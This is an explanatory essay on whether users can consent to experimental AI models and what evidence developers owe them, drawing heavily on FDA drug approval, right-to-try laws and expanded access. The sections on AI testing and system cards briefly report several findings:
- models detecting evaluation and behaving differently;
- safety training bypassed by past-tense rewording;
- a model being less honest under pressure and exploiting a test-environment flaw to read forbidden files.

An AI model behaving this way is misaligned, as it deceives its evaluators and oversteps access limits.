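# Consent to Untested AI Systems and the Evidence Developers Owe in Return

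## Early access, untested systems and what a developer might owe

AI developers often offer both an older model whose test results they have published and a newer, more capable one labelled "experimental", "preview" or "beta". A man who looks after his elderly mother might want to know whether any of her eight prescriptions clash. The older model does poorly with long lists, while the newer one handles them well, but the developer warns users that the newer model is experimental and can make mistakes. He accepts the terms and pastes in the list.

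His choice raises two questions. The first is what his agreement justifies. It might clear the developer of blame if the model misses a dangerous combination of medicines, or it might show only that he wanted the newer product. The second is what the developer owes him in return. Most of the argument here is about evidence, and whether the developer must find out how often the model gets medicines wrong and tell him.

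He can learn little from the label. Google, for instance, labels its Gemini models by how settled they are. A "stable" model usually does not change, and Google recommends it for most finished products. A "preview" model may also be used in finished products, though Google can retire it at two weeks' notice. "Experimental" models are typically unsuitable for finished products, and Google releases them to gather feedback and get its latest work to developers quickly. None of these definitions includes safety testing. Google also offers a "latest" setting that points to the newest release whatever its label, so an app built on it can move from a stable model to an experimental one without its users choosing anything.

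### How a medicine reaches patients

Medicine has the most developed rules on how much must be known about a product before strangers take it, and people arguing about early access to AI often borrow from them. In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal data, manufacturing details and study plans. The FDA then has 30 days to respond. According to its guide *Step 3*, the FDA can halt a study, even if every volunteer has agreed to join, because the risk to volunteers is unreasonable, the material given to them is misleading, or the company has supplied too little information about the risks.

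Trials in people then run in phases.

| Phase | People | Length | What researchers mainly learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, healthy or ill | Several months | What dose the body tolerates, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about side effects, first data on whether the drug works | About 33% |
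| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific group, most of the safety data | About 25–30% |

Phase 1 cannot show that a drug works, and phase 2 is still too small to settle the question. Size also limits what researchers can learn about harm. Suppose a side effect affects one person in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one case among 100 people who take the drug is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Among 3,000 people it is about 95%. Real trials with that many participants are somewhat less likely to catch the side effect, because some participants usually take a placebo or an older drug. Even a good phase 3 trial can miss side effects that are rarer or slower to appear, which is why companies sometimes run phase 4 studies on several thousand people after approval.

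The amount of evidence required for approval is partly a policy choice, and the FDA recently changed its policy. The agency long expected two large controlled trials. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), written by two senior FDA officials, made the default one such trial plus "confirmative evidence", which can be a second trial, animal models, results from related drugs, or real-world data, meaning data from ordinary use. *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (Associated Press, 2026) described the change as the latest of several meant to get medical products to people faster.

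Early access exists because some patients cannot wait for a drug to be developed and approved. Development generally takes at least ten years, according to NYU Langone's *Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access Frequently Asked Questions*. Most people who get an unapproved drug do so by joining a trial. Those who cannot join one have two routes in the United States. Under expanded access, the regulator and an ethics board review the request, and the doctor must collect safety data. Under right-to-try laws, a patient can take a drug without either review once it has completed phase 1. Neither route requires the company to supply the drug.

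According to the FDA, a third of the drugs that enter phase 2 go on to phase 3, and 25–30% of those get past it, so only 8–10% get through both phases. Some of the rest will have failed because they were ineffective rather than harmful. Still, a right-to-try patient is usually taking a drug that will never reach pharmacies. That can be a sensible choice for someone with a fatal disease and no approved treatment left, but the man with the prescription list has a tested alternative on the same screen and a pharmacist nearby.

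### What testing an AI system involves

AI has no fixed sequence of testing phases. Developers choose from a set of methods, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys. Capability tests measure what a model can do, often with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Some of these tests check for dangerous skills, such as helping with a cyberattack. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find its weak points. Field tests and user studies examine what happens when people rely on the model. After release, developers can monitor how it behaves and collect incident reports.

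Each method misses things. A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Red teams can adapt their attacks to the system, but what they find depends on who they are, how long they try and what access they have, so finding nothing may only mean that they ran out of time. Researchers have got past safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

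Bengio and colleagues call the distance between test results and behaviour in real use the "evaluation gap", and two of their examples are directly relevant to the man and his mother. In one study, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions. A test on pharmacology questions could show that the new model can identify which drugs clash, but it would take a study with users to find out whether people type in the list correctly, leave out the herbal remedy, or stop a tablet because of the answer.

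None of this yet measures benefit and the rate of harm for a defined group of people, as a phase 3 trial does. Computer scientists cannot yet give solid numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI evaluation as an emerging science and an immature field. Developers asked to "test first" can therefore only run the best tests available, and people can reasonably disagree about how much those tests are worth.

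The nearest thing AI has had to phases is staged release. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, released larger and larger versions, and put out the full model that November. The practice did not catch on, and companies settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. But in April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the general market, giving it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic also published 244 pages on the model's tests and behaviour, which shows that a "preview" can come with far more evidence than most finished products.

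### Model cards and system cards

Documents like that one descend from the much shorter model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a model should attach a record of one or two pages. They were reacting to face-recognition and other commercial systems whose systematic errors came to light only after people were using them. Their model card covers who built the model and when, what it is for, how the developers measured its performance and on what data, and how well it works for different groups of people. It also lists "out-of-scope" uses, an idea they took partly from warning labels on food and toys.

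A system card covers the same ground for a whole product, including its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and reports tests in seven areas, from cybersecurity and the handling of harmful requests to general capabilities. It includes unflattering findings. The model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and during outside testing it used a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have accessed. Anthropic calls one result, on running influence campaigns, inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Outside evaluators contributed, but Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, which limits how much readers can rely on the card despite its candor.

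### When evidence is missing

People call a system "untested" in at least three situations, and the developer's fault, if there is one, differs between them.

Sometimes nobody has done the tests. No one at the company tried the new model on lists of medicines, so the developer can tell the man only that. Neither of them knows how well the model handles such lists, and they can't find out without testing it.

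In other cases, the developer has tested the system but has not released the results. For example, Google told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through testing before release, though it had no model card out at the time. To users, an evaluated but undisclosed system looks the same as an untested one, but the developer has the results and could correct this by publishing them.

In the remaining situation, the developer tested the system for one use and offers it for another. This is easy to overlook because the system has a card, possibly a long one. A model that did well on single questions may be sold as a companion that people talk to every night for a year. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that tests of single outputs cannot support claims about such sustained use. Providers should state which patterns of use they tested, on whom, and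 for how long they followed people up. A tool for one isolated task would need much less.

An unevaluated system is one offered for a use in which nobody has adequately tested its safety. This includes models that were never tested and models tested only for something else. It excludes models whose developers have test results but haven't released them, because the complaint there is about secrecy.

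### Four things a developer might owe

An evidence duty is an obligation on the developer to produce or share knowledge about a system's safety. It could take any of four forms, which in the case of the medicines might look like this:

- Test first: before opening the model to the public, the developer has pharmacists check its answers on several hundred real prescription lists.
- Disclose: next to the word "experimental", it states that nobody has tested the model on patients who take more than five drugs.
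- Collect during use: it asks users to report wrong answers and follows up a sample of conversations, with permission.
- Publish and act: it releases the error counts every quarter, and switches off advice on medicines if they pass a limit set beforehand.

Drug companies have to do a version of all four. They finish each trial phase before starting the next, tell volunteers about the risks, report serious side effects while a trial is running and hand in study reports when it ends. An AI developer can easily meet some of these duties without the others. A developer that announces "we have not tested this" is telling the truth, but it learns nothing about the system by doing so. Another might record every error, and so learn how its system fails, but keep the figures to itself.

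Testing also takes money and time, and a company that delays a release may lose customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* addresses the objection that long studies hold back useful products. It proposes scaling the evidence to what the developer claims for the product and to how the product could plausibly do harm. That seems right as far as it goes, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence each product needs, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to make modest claims for its product while letting people use it for more than it claims.

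### What counts as agreement

Ticking a box is a form of consent, but informed consent requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must be capable of making the decision, be told the relevant information, understand it, and agree voluntarily. A person also agrees to something under a particular description. The man agreed to use a model that "can make mistakes", which is true of every model, and it is not obvious that he also agreed to use one that nobody had tested on prescriptions.

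He is a competent adult, and his choice is free enough as long as the older model stays available. His consent is weakest on disclosure. Courts have used three standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient, and they give different results here. If the test is what professionals customarily mention, a one-line notice may pass, since such notices are common. If it is what a reasonable person would want to know, he should probably hear whether anyone tested the model on medicines. If it is what this particular person would want to know, his mother's eight prescriptions are relevant too. He also has to understand what he is told. People can take in less of a form when it is too long, and a link to a 200-page card could easily have that effect. It is harder still to say how far anyone can consent to a risk that nobody has measured.

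In medical ethics, consent is mainly a requirement that a doctor must meet before going ahead. Meeting it does not make every procedure permissible. Under American drug law, for example, the FDA can halt a trial even when all the volunteers are willing. The four main positions on untested AI systems differ over whether consent should work the same way there. The first, which draws on right-to-try laws and commercial spaceflight, holds that adults who know a system is untested may accept the risk, and that the developer owes them little beyond honesty. The second treats early access as an exchange, modeled on expanded access, in which people get the system sooner and the developer must collect and report evidence while they use it. The third follows the model of drug approval and requires adequate testing before any general release, even if users are willing to accept the risk. The fourth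 regards the release of an unevaluated system as an experiment on its users, and would hold the developer to the rules of research on human subjects, including independent review.

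## The case that informed adults may accept untested risks

A competent adult may refuse a treatment that would save her life. Her doctors can argue with her, but they may not operate against her will or trick her into taking a pill. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan thinks people should have the same right to take a drug that doctors and regulators advise against. She makes the case at length in her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) and more briefly in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a debate with two critics and one ally. Libertarians had argued for years that patients should be free to accept the risks of experimental treatments, but Teira writes in a review of the book, also titled *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, that academic philosophers had taken almost no notice.

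### The argument

Flanigan starts from people's authority over their own bodies. In *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, Roberts (2020) retells Flanigan's example of two people with diabetes. Frida's doctor recommends insulin, but she would rather try diet and exercise. Karl's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but Karl knows he won't keep it up and wants insulin. Frida can refuse insulin even though her health may suffer, but Karl can't buy it without a prescription. Flanigan sees no moral difference between the two cases, and concludes that anyone who accepts informed consent in the clinic has to accept it in the pharmacy.

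Unlike Frida, who only needs people to leave her alone, Karl needs somebody to sell him something. Flanigan replies that a ban on sellers can violate a buyer's right, just as a law against providing abortions restricts the right to have one even if it never punishes the woman. She doesn't think anyone has to supply Karl, or to do so cheaply. Her reply shows that rules on sellers affect buyers' freedom, but not that the freedom to buy matters as much as the freedom to refuse treatment. Treating them as equal is probably the weakest step in the argument. Plenty of people who would never force insulin on Frida are content for the state to control what shops sell.

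She also thinks regulators are judging something outside their expertise. They can find out how often a drug damages hearing, but not how much that would matter to a particular person. A violinist and a carpenter could reasonably choose differently, yet an approval decision imposes one answer on both. Alison Bateman-House, a bioethicist and one of the critics in Cato Unbound, replies that people live with general rules, such as speed limits, about many risks on which they differ, and that regulators can ask patients what they want. In 2015 the FDA approved a weight-loss implant that had missed its target in a trial, after a study found that eligible patients would accept its risks for the weight loss it did produce. Asking patients makes the general rule better informed, but the rule still applies to people with unusual preferences.

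Waiting also does harm. In *Safeguarding the Right to Try*, Sandefur quotes the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who wrote that anyone who delays by a year a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year is responsible for those deaths. Sandefur, who helped draft the right-to-try laws, works at the Goldwater Institute, the think tank behind them. Flanigan adds that an informed adult can consent to the dangers of an unapproved drug, but nobody consents to the dangers of slow regulation.

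Savulescu's example assumes that the drug is a cure. Only about one in ten of the drugs that enter phase 2 get through phase 3, so holding back ten of them denies patients roughly one that works and spares them nine that failed their tests. Early access may still be better for patients if the disease is fatal and the one good drug is very effective, but showing that requires counting the failures as well as the successes. Craig Klugman, the other critic, brings up thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide in the 1950s and 1960s but only 17 in the United States, where the FDA had not approved it at the time. Sandefur answers that the safety rules already in force kept the drug out, so the case cannot justify the proof of effectiveness that Congress began to require in 1962. She is right, but her answer relies on a safety review before sale, which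 Flanigan would abolish.

The last part of the argument is that the law should be consistent. It lets people drink, climb cliffs without ropes and work on fishing boats. Some American states let dying patients end their lives with a doctor's help. According to Sandefur, one prescription in five is for a use that the FDA has never evaluated. It seems odd to allow all this but forbid a dying patient who understands the risk to take a drug that other patients are already taking in a trial. But a critic could remove the inconsistency by tightening the looser rules, and Klugman notes that the state restricts even alcohol in many ways.

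Flanigan argues from both rights and results, but puts more weight on rights. The argument from results assumes that people generally choose well for themselves, which, as Roberts explains, could turn out to be false. If doctors became reliably better at serving patients' interests than patients are, that argument would favour letting the doctors decide. The argument from rights would still stand, though Roberts thinks it would become hard to believe if the freedom to choose ruined a great many lives.

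### What the company still owes

Flanigan accepts laws against fraud and mislabelling because a patient deceived by the seller has not made an informed choice. She would forbid manufacturers to hide or misstate risks they know about, and make them pay for any harm that results if they do. The FDA would still test and certify drugs, but it could no longer keep uncertified ones off the market. Pharmacists could keep dangerous drugs behind the counter and check that buyers were competent to decide.

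This duty of honesty has a large gap. Flanigan thinks hiding a risk is wrong because it deceives people, so on her view a manufacturer does nothing wrong if it openly says it is withholding what it knows. Anyone who buys the drug anyway has agreed to an unknown risk. Roberts, who broadly agrees with her, thinks this leaves the duty to disclose poorly supported. An AI developer could use the same exception. It could test a model on prescription lists, find a high error rate, and post a notice that it has results it won't release. The man with his mother's eight prescriptions would know he was taking a risk, but only the developer would know how large it was.

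Roberts also asks how a warning has to reach people. In his example, a hiker walks towards a bridge that a certification board lists as unsafe on a website he has never seen. Flanigan agrees that a bystander may stop him because he doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, so publishing the warning somewhere cannot be enough. A 200-page system card behind a link is much like the board's website, since users may never have read it.

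Flanigan's critics doubt that honesty is enough, even when people understand the warning. Bateman-House points out that ordinary appointments are often too rushed for real informed consent, and calls it abandonment to rely on patients' autonomy without making sure they are informed. Klugman's objection matters more for untested systems. Without rigorous trials, he argues, nobody has the facts that an honest company would disclose. He expects drug companies, which already complain about the cost of trials, to cut back on them once they have the choice. Flanigan answers in Cato Unbound that insurers could refuse to pay for uncertified drugs, which would give companies a reason to test. That might work for medicines, and large firms that buy AI tools could similarly insist on test results, but someone using a chatbot at home has no insurer to do it for them.

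Others who hold this view ask for slightly more. Singer (2026), in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?*, wants independent organisations to rate treatments but have no power to block them. In a piece for the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where he is a senior fellow, he proposes giving companies and doctors clearer protection from lawsuits, except in cases of fraud or gross negligence. He would also keep a requirement to report basic outcomes and serious, unexpected side effects. He doesn't ask companies to prove that a treatment works before patients can have it.

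### Two defeats in court

American patients have brought claims of this kind to federal court and lost. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), people dying of cancer wanted Laetrile, an unapproved drug that the FDA's commissioner had called a public health menace. An appeals court sided with them, reasoning that the FDA's standards made no sense for patients who would die of cancer regardless. The Supreme Court reversed. It found no evidence that Congress had meant to exempt drugs for the terminally ill, and it held that a drug can be unsafe even for a dying patient if the chance of benefit doesn't offset the potential harm. The Court was interpreting the statute and did not decide whether patients have a constitutional right that overrides it.

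Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001, aged 21. Her doctors had found a promising drug, but she could not join the trials because they were for colon cancer and hers was in her head and neck. Her father founded a group which argued, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to drugs that have passed basic safety testing. A three-judge appeals panel ruled in the group's favour in 2006. The full court reversed the decision in 2007, because it found a history of growing drug regulation and no traditional right to take any level of risk with experimental drugs. It left the balance between risk and benefit to elected legislatures.

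Sandefur thinks the judges described the right too narrowly. The law has long let people kill in self-defence, and it holds people liable for blocking a rescue, so in her view it should also let a dying patient try a drug. The comparison assumes that the drug will save the patient, which nobody knows after phase 1. She also tries to distinguish the case from right-to-try laws because those cover only drugs that have passed basic safety tests, but by her own account the Alliance was asking for the same kind of drug. She is more convincing when she points out that the court deferred to legislatures, which have since acted. Colorado passed the first right-to-try law in 2014, and 36 more states had followed by 2017.

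Supporters often cite Ebrahim Delpassand, a Houston doctor who treated 78 cancer patients under the Texas law within a year and told the Senate that many had outlived their prognosis. His drug had already completed all three phases of trials, so his results are weak evidence about drugs that have completed only phase 1. Klugman also objected that Delpassand had produced no records to support his account.

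### The federal Right to Try Act

The national law, U.S. Congress' *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018), took effect in May 2018. To qualify, patients must have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify the last two points, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor directly for doing so. The patient or a legal representative must consent in writing. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial and must not be approved for any use. Its maker must still be developing it and must either have applied for approval or be running a trial that could support an application.

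The Act doesn't specify what patients must learn before they sign, and it exempts these drugs from the FDA's usual rules on consent and ethics review. It keeps the rules on labelling and promotion, so companies still may not advertise the drugs as safe or effective.

Patients give up most of their power to sue. Manufacturers face no liability for a drug they supply in compliance with the Act. Doctors and pharmacists have the same protection unless they were reckless or grossly negligent, or caused harm intentionally. As Congress laid out the text, that exception does not extend to manufacturers. Deceived patients might argue that the company hadn't complied with the Act, but on its face the Act protects manufacturers more than the theory behind it would. Flanigan would hold them liable for risks they knew about and hid, and Singer for fraud and gross negligence.

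The Act also limits how the FDA may use the results. The agency may not delay or refuse approval because a patient did badly, unless a senior official finds in writing that the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. The company can ask the FDA to consider outcomes, and presumably will when they are good. Sandefur had complained of the opposite bias in expanded access, where she said bad results could count against a company and good ones did not help it. Companies must still send the FDA a yearly summary of doses, patients, uses and known serious side effects.

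Few people have used the law. Singer cites 12 drugs between 2018 and 2022 and a few more each year since. He blames the low use on the risks companies, doctors and hospitals face if they take part.

### Montana's experimental treatment centres

Montana's *SB 535* (2025) goes much further because patients need not be dying or even seriously ill. They must evaluate the approved alternatives, get a recommendation from a health-care provider and give informed consent. The law refers to a patient's "desired health outcomes" as well as to diseases, so it can cover healthy people who want to age more slowly. The treatment must have completed phase 1, but it need not still be in an FDA-approved trial if a qualified medical institution has documented its safety.

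The law also creates licensed centres that specialise in such treatments. A centre pays $10,000 to apply and $5,000 a year to renew, and it must put 2% of its net profits towards free treatment for Montana residents or a fund that helps them buy health insurance. According to The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025), a House committee added the 2% rule and removed a clause that would have shielded providers from liability. Montana law still provides some immunity, and centres must print the full text of that provision in every patient agreement.

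The detailed rules took effect on 25 July 2026. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires each centre to have a review board of at least five people with no stake in the business, including a Montana doctor, a researcher who understands clinical data, and an ethicist. The board meets monthly, decides which treatment protocols the centre may offer, and publishes a yearly summary of outcomes and serious side effects. Centres must report any serious side effect to the state within five days.

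A board like this can reject a protocol that patients want, which is the kind of veto Flanigan opposes. The state's consent rules are also weaker than her theory requires. Members of the public asked the department to make centres include phase 1 information in consent forms, write the forms at a sixth-grade reading level and explain in plain language which legal claims patients give up. The department declined, replying that patients are responsible for understanding a form before they sign it. SB 535 had already removed a requirement that the form mention the possibility of new or worse symptoms. If the scheme is justified on the grounds that informed adults may choose, it is strange to require so little of the forms meant to inform them.

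As of September 2026 it was unclear whether any centre had opened. Inc. Russia describes a review board set up by an organisation called Infinita, which charges $12,500 per application and whose members include a Jessica Flanigan, probably the philosopher. On 8 September, MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval. A board's approval doesn't license a centre or give the drug any standing with the FDA. Mondaq's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways To Access Experimental Treatments?* warns companies that taking part could complicate their insurance, their liability and their dealings with the agency.

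### From drugs to chatbots

Adam Thierer made a broader version of the argument in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), written at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. He thinks people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He also thinks lawsuits and consumer-protection law can deal with most problems afterwards. This puts the burden of proof on critics. When nobody has tested a system, critics have no more evidence than the developer does, so the release goes ahead by default.

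Montana's legislators wrote a similar default into law in 2025. Under the state's Right to Compute Act, the government may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. Supporters defend the Act on grounds of property and free expression, so nobody has to show a need for the technology. The Act leaves open what developers should tell their users.

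Need would be a weak justification for most uses of untested AI anyway. Unlike a right-to-try patient, the man with the prescription list has other options, and he loses only some convenience if he waits six months for test results on the new model. Waiting could do more harm to someone who lives hours from a clinic and has nobody else to ask. That is a good reason to give such people early access, but an ordinary experimental release is open to everyone who accepts the terms.

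The appeal to liberty holds up better because it doesn't depend on need. Flanigan's examples of risky choices that the law leaves alone include getting a bad tattoo, which nobody needs. Her argument is even stronger for chatbots in one respect, since they mostly produce information, and adults don't usually need permission to read things that may be wrong. But she gives special weight to choices about one's own body, which makes the argument weaker for uses such as asking a chatbot to draft a contract. The man isn't deciding about his own body either, since his mother will take the tablets.

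People also differ in how many mistakes they will put up with, and a developer can't know each person's standard. But to apply his own standard, the man has to know roughly how often the new model gets drug combinations wrong, and he can't work that out by thinking about what he values.

Flanigan, Sandefur and Singer mainly argue against a regulator that keeps willing patients from willing sellers. The man can already open the experimental model, so he has the freedom they want for patients but lacks information. A rule requiring the developer to publish its test results would take nothing away from him, and it fits Flanigan's case for honest labelling, apart from her exception for open disclaimers. A rule requiring the developer to run tests before release could reduce his access, because the developer might postpone or drop the model. Defenders of this position would object to that rule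 even if the tests were good.

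## The case for access in exchange for evidence

Suppose 10,000 people paste a list of medicines into the experimental model in its first week, and it misses a dangerous combination in 50 of the lists. If nobody checks the answers, the next week's 10,000 users will run the same risk without knowing any more about it.

Those who regard early access as a bargain accept the first week because, like Flanigan, they think adults may use a product before anyone has finished testing it. They object to the second week because they think users accept uncertainty on the understanding that the developer is working to reduce it. On this view, a developer may release early, but it must then gather evidence, report it and act on it.

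### Why the developer would owe evidence

One reason is reciprocity. Early users take a risk and find faults that the developer would otherwise have had to pay testers to find. Someone who gains from another person's risk ought to give something fitting back. The developer would owe this return to the early users themselves, so it should read their reports, fix what they found, and warn the man if it later learns that answers like his were wrong. Reciprocity doesn't obviously require it to tell anyone else. A sceptic can reply that the man has already had his return, because he got a better model months early and perhaps for free. That seems right when the product is good and free, so reciprocity alone supports a fairly small duty.

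Fairness to later users supports a larger obligation. If the developer learns nothing from the first 10,000 people, their exposure to the model's mistakes protects nobody else. The developer therefore needs records good enough to estimate how often the model fails. Suppose pharmacists check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no dangerous mistake. A model that failed on one list in every 100 would produce 300 answers without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below 1%. After 3,000 answers with no dangerous mistake, it is probably below 0.1%. Fairness also requires the developer to publish these figures, since later users can't act on results they never see. Early users may owe something too, because pharmacists can only check real lists if people like the man let the developer keep and study them, and his list contains his mother's medical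 details.

The developer also controls the data. The man sees one answer and may never learn that it was wrong. If his mother becomes dizzy, he may put it down to her age. Only the developer can compare thousands of conversations, and it can do so cheaply. This is a reason to make the developer collect the evidence, rather than users or a regulator, or to make it open its records to outside researchers. The argument is weaker for a company that publishes a model for people to run on their own computers, because that company sees none of the conversations. Controlling the data also isn't enough to create a duty to study it. A phone company could learn a lot from its customers' calls, but most of them would rather it didn't. There must be another reason to collect the evidence, such as fairness to the next users.

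### How AIDS patients changed the rules

The medical version of this bargain took its present form during the AIDS epidemic. American doctors had long obtained unapproved drugs for individual patients, mostly through informal arrangements with the FDA. In a 1986 trial, AZT kept people with AIDS alive longer, and its maker began supplying it outside the trial. More than 4,000 patients received it before the FDA approved it in March 1987. Two months later the agency added "treatment use" to its regulations, which allowed companies to give a drug still in trials to people with a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative.

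This helped little when a drug was at an earlier stage. In October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters. Activists, many of them from the group ACT UP, pressed for a "parallel track" that would give a drug to people who could not join its trial while the trial went on. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, endorsed the idea in 1989. That autumn Bristol-Myers began supplying its drug ddI this way, and more than 20,000 people took it before its approval in 1991. The government made the parallel track formal policy in April 1992.

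Some researchers worried that patients would stop joining trials, where they might be given an older drug, if they could get the new one from their own doctor. Patients had reason to worry too, since they needed to know which drugs worked. The maker of stavudine, the first drug to go through the formal parallel track, combined access with research by assigning patients at random to one of two doses. Everyone got the drug, and the company could still compare the doses.

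### How expanded access works

The current rules date from 2009. Under section 312.305 of the FDA's regulations, every use has to meet three conditions:

- The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, with no comparable or satisfactory alternative.
- The possible benefit justifies the possible risks, and those risks are not unreasonable given the disease.
- Supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could support its approval.

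The last condition protects later patients. Even a dying patient who consents can't get the drug through this route if supplying it would stop researchers from finding out whether it works.

The regulations then set out three tiers. They give no numerical limits, but they demand more evidence as more people take the drug.

| Tier | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One patient | Enough for the doctor to judge that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease |
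| Intermediate-size group | Enough safety data to justify a trial of about that size, and at least preliminary evidence that the drug works or plausibly could |
| Wide treatment use, serious disease | Ordinarily phase 3 data, or compelling data from completed phase 2 trials |
| Wide treatment use, immediately life-threatening disease | Ordinarily phase 2 or 3 data, sometimes less |

For wide treatment use, the company must also be actively seeking approval and either be running the necessary trials or have finished them. A company can't easily avoid the higher tiers by treating patients one at a time, because if the FDA receives many similar requests, it can ask the company to set up a group programme.

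For a single patient, a doctor first asks the company for the drug. If the company agrees, the doctor sends the FDA a short form with the patient's history and a treatment plan. An ethics board reviews the plan, or its chair can approve it alone. The patient gives informed consent under the same rules as in a trial. In an emergency, the FDA can agree by phone, and the doctor then has five working days to tell the ethics board and 15 to send the paperwork. When treatment ends, the doctor sends the FDA a summary of the results, including any side effects.

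In the larger programmes the company usually has most of these duties. It has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect that the drug may have caused, or seven if the effect was fatal or life-threatening, and it must also file an annual report. The FDA allows about 99% of requests, sometimes after changing the dose or the monitoring, and can halt a programme that becomes too dangerous. Its new guidance on expanded access, issued in November 2025, explains the regulations but cannot change these conditions.

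Expanded access only partly fits the idea of a bargain. In single-patient cases the doctor usually does the reporting, so the company that will profit from the drug may contribute little beyond the drug. But the patient gets an outside check on the risk, and someone has to record what happened.

### TEMPO: unauthorised devices under supervision

In December 2025 the FDA announced a similar arrangement for software and other digital devices. A company generally needs the agency's authorisation before selling a device for treating a disease. According to the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), selected companies can offer their devices before they have authorisation. The agency allows this through enforcement discretion, which means it leaves its rules in place but says it won't enforce some of them.

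The pilot covers common chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain, depression and anxiety. Patients must be under a clinician's supervision, and the FDA intends to exclude devices that could pose a serious risk. The FDA suggests that companies submit data showing that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help, along with a plan for limiting risks, goals for patients' results and a date for seeking authorisation. Companies admitted to the pilot must collect real-world data and share it with the agency. The FDA gives every six months as an example of how often they might report harms and new risks.

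The FDA's discretion applies only to care under ACCESS, a ten-year payment scheme run by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that a company offering the same device elsewhere still needs authorisation. Under ACCESS, Medicare makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition, and the full amount depends on whether patients improve. TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model* reports payments of $180 to $360 for a patient's first year, starting on 5 July 2026. Medicare also plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were.

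The rules on consent are loose. Companies can ask the FDA not to enforce its usual requirements for informed consent and ethics review, both of which apply in expanded access. Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* quotes a separate Medicare requirement that care providers obtain "enhanced consent" by telling patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive certain data. This doesn't require anyone to explain what remains unknown about the device, and a patient could easily take "FDA pilot" to mean that the FDA has approved it.

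By 1 September 2026, eight weeks after ACCESS began, the FDA had admitted four devices to TEMPO, which has room for about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. The first, announced on 22 July (FDA, 2026), was Dexcom's Glucose Health Program. It combines glucose data with "AI insights" and guidance, and is meant to help screen for diabetes and improve blood sugar in people with prediabetes. The second was Cadence's HypertensionOS, which proposes starting or changing blood-pressure drugs for a clinician to approve. Cadence calls its wider platform AI-enabled, but Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) found that the dosing logic described in public uses fixed rules, not machine learning. MedTech Dive reported the next two, an app from SonderMind for adults with anxiety or depression and Limbic's Unpacked, an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. At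 least two of the four, Dexcom's program and Unpacked, therefore use AI, and Unpacked relies on it most.

Patients using Unpacked have scheduled 20-minute calls with the AI. Limbic says licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over treatment. Unpacked excludes patients with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders or dementia, among others, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices to market.

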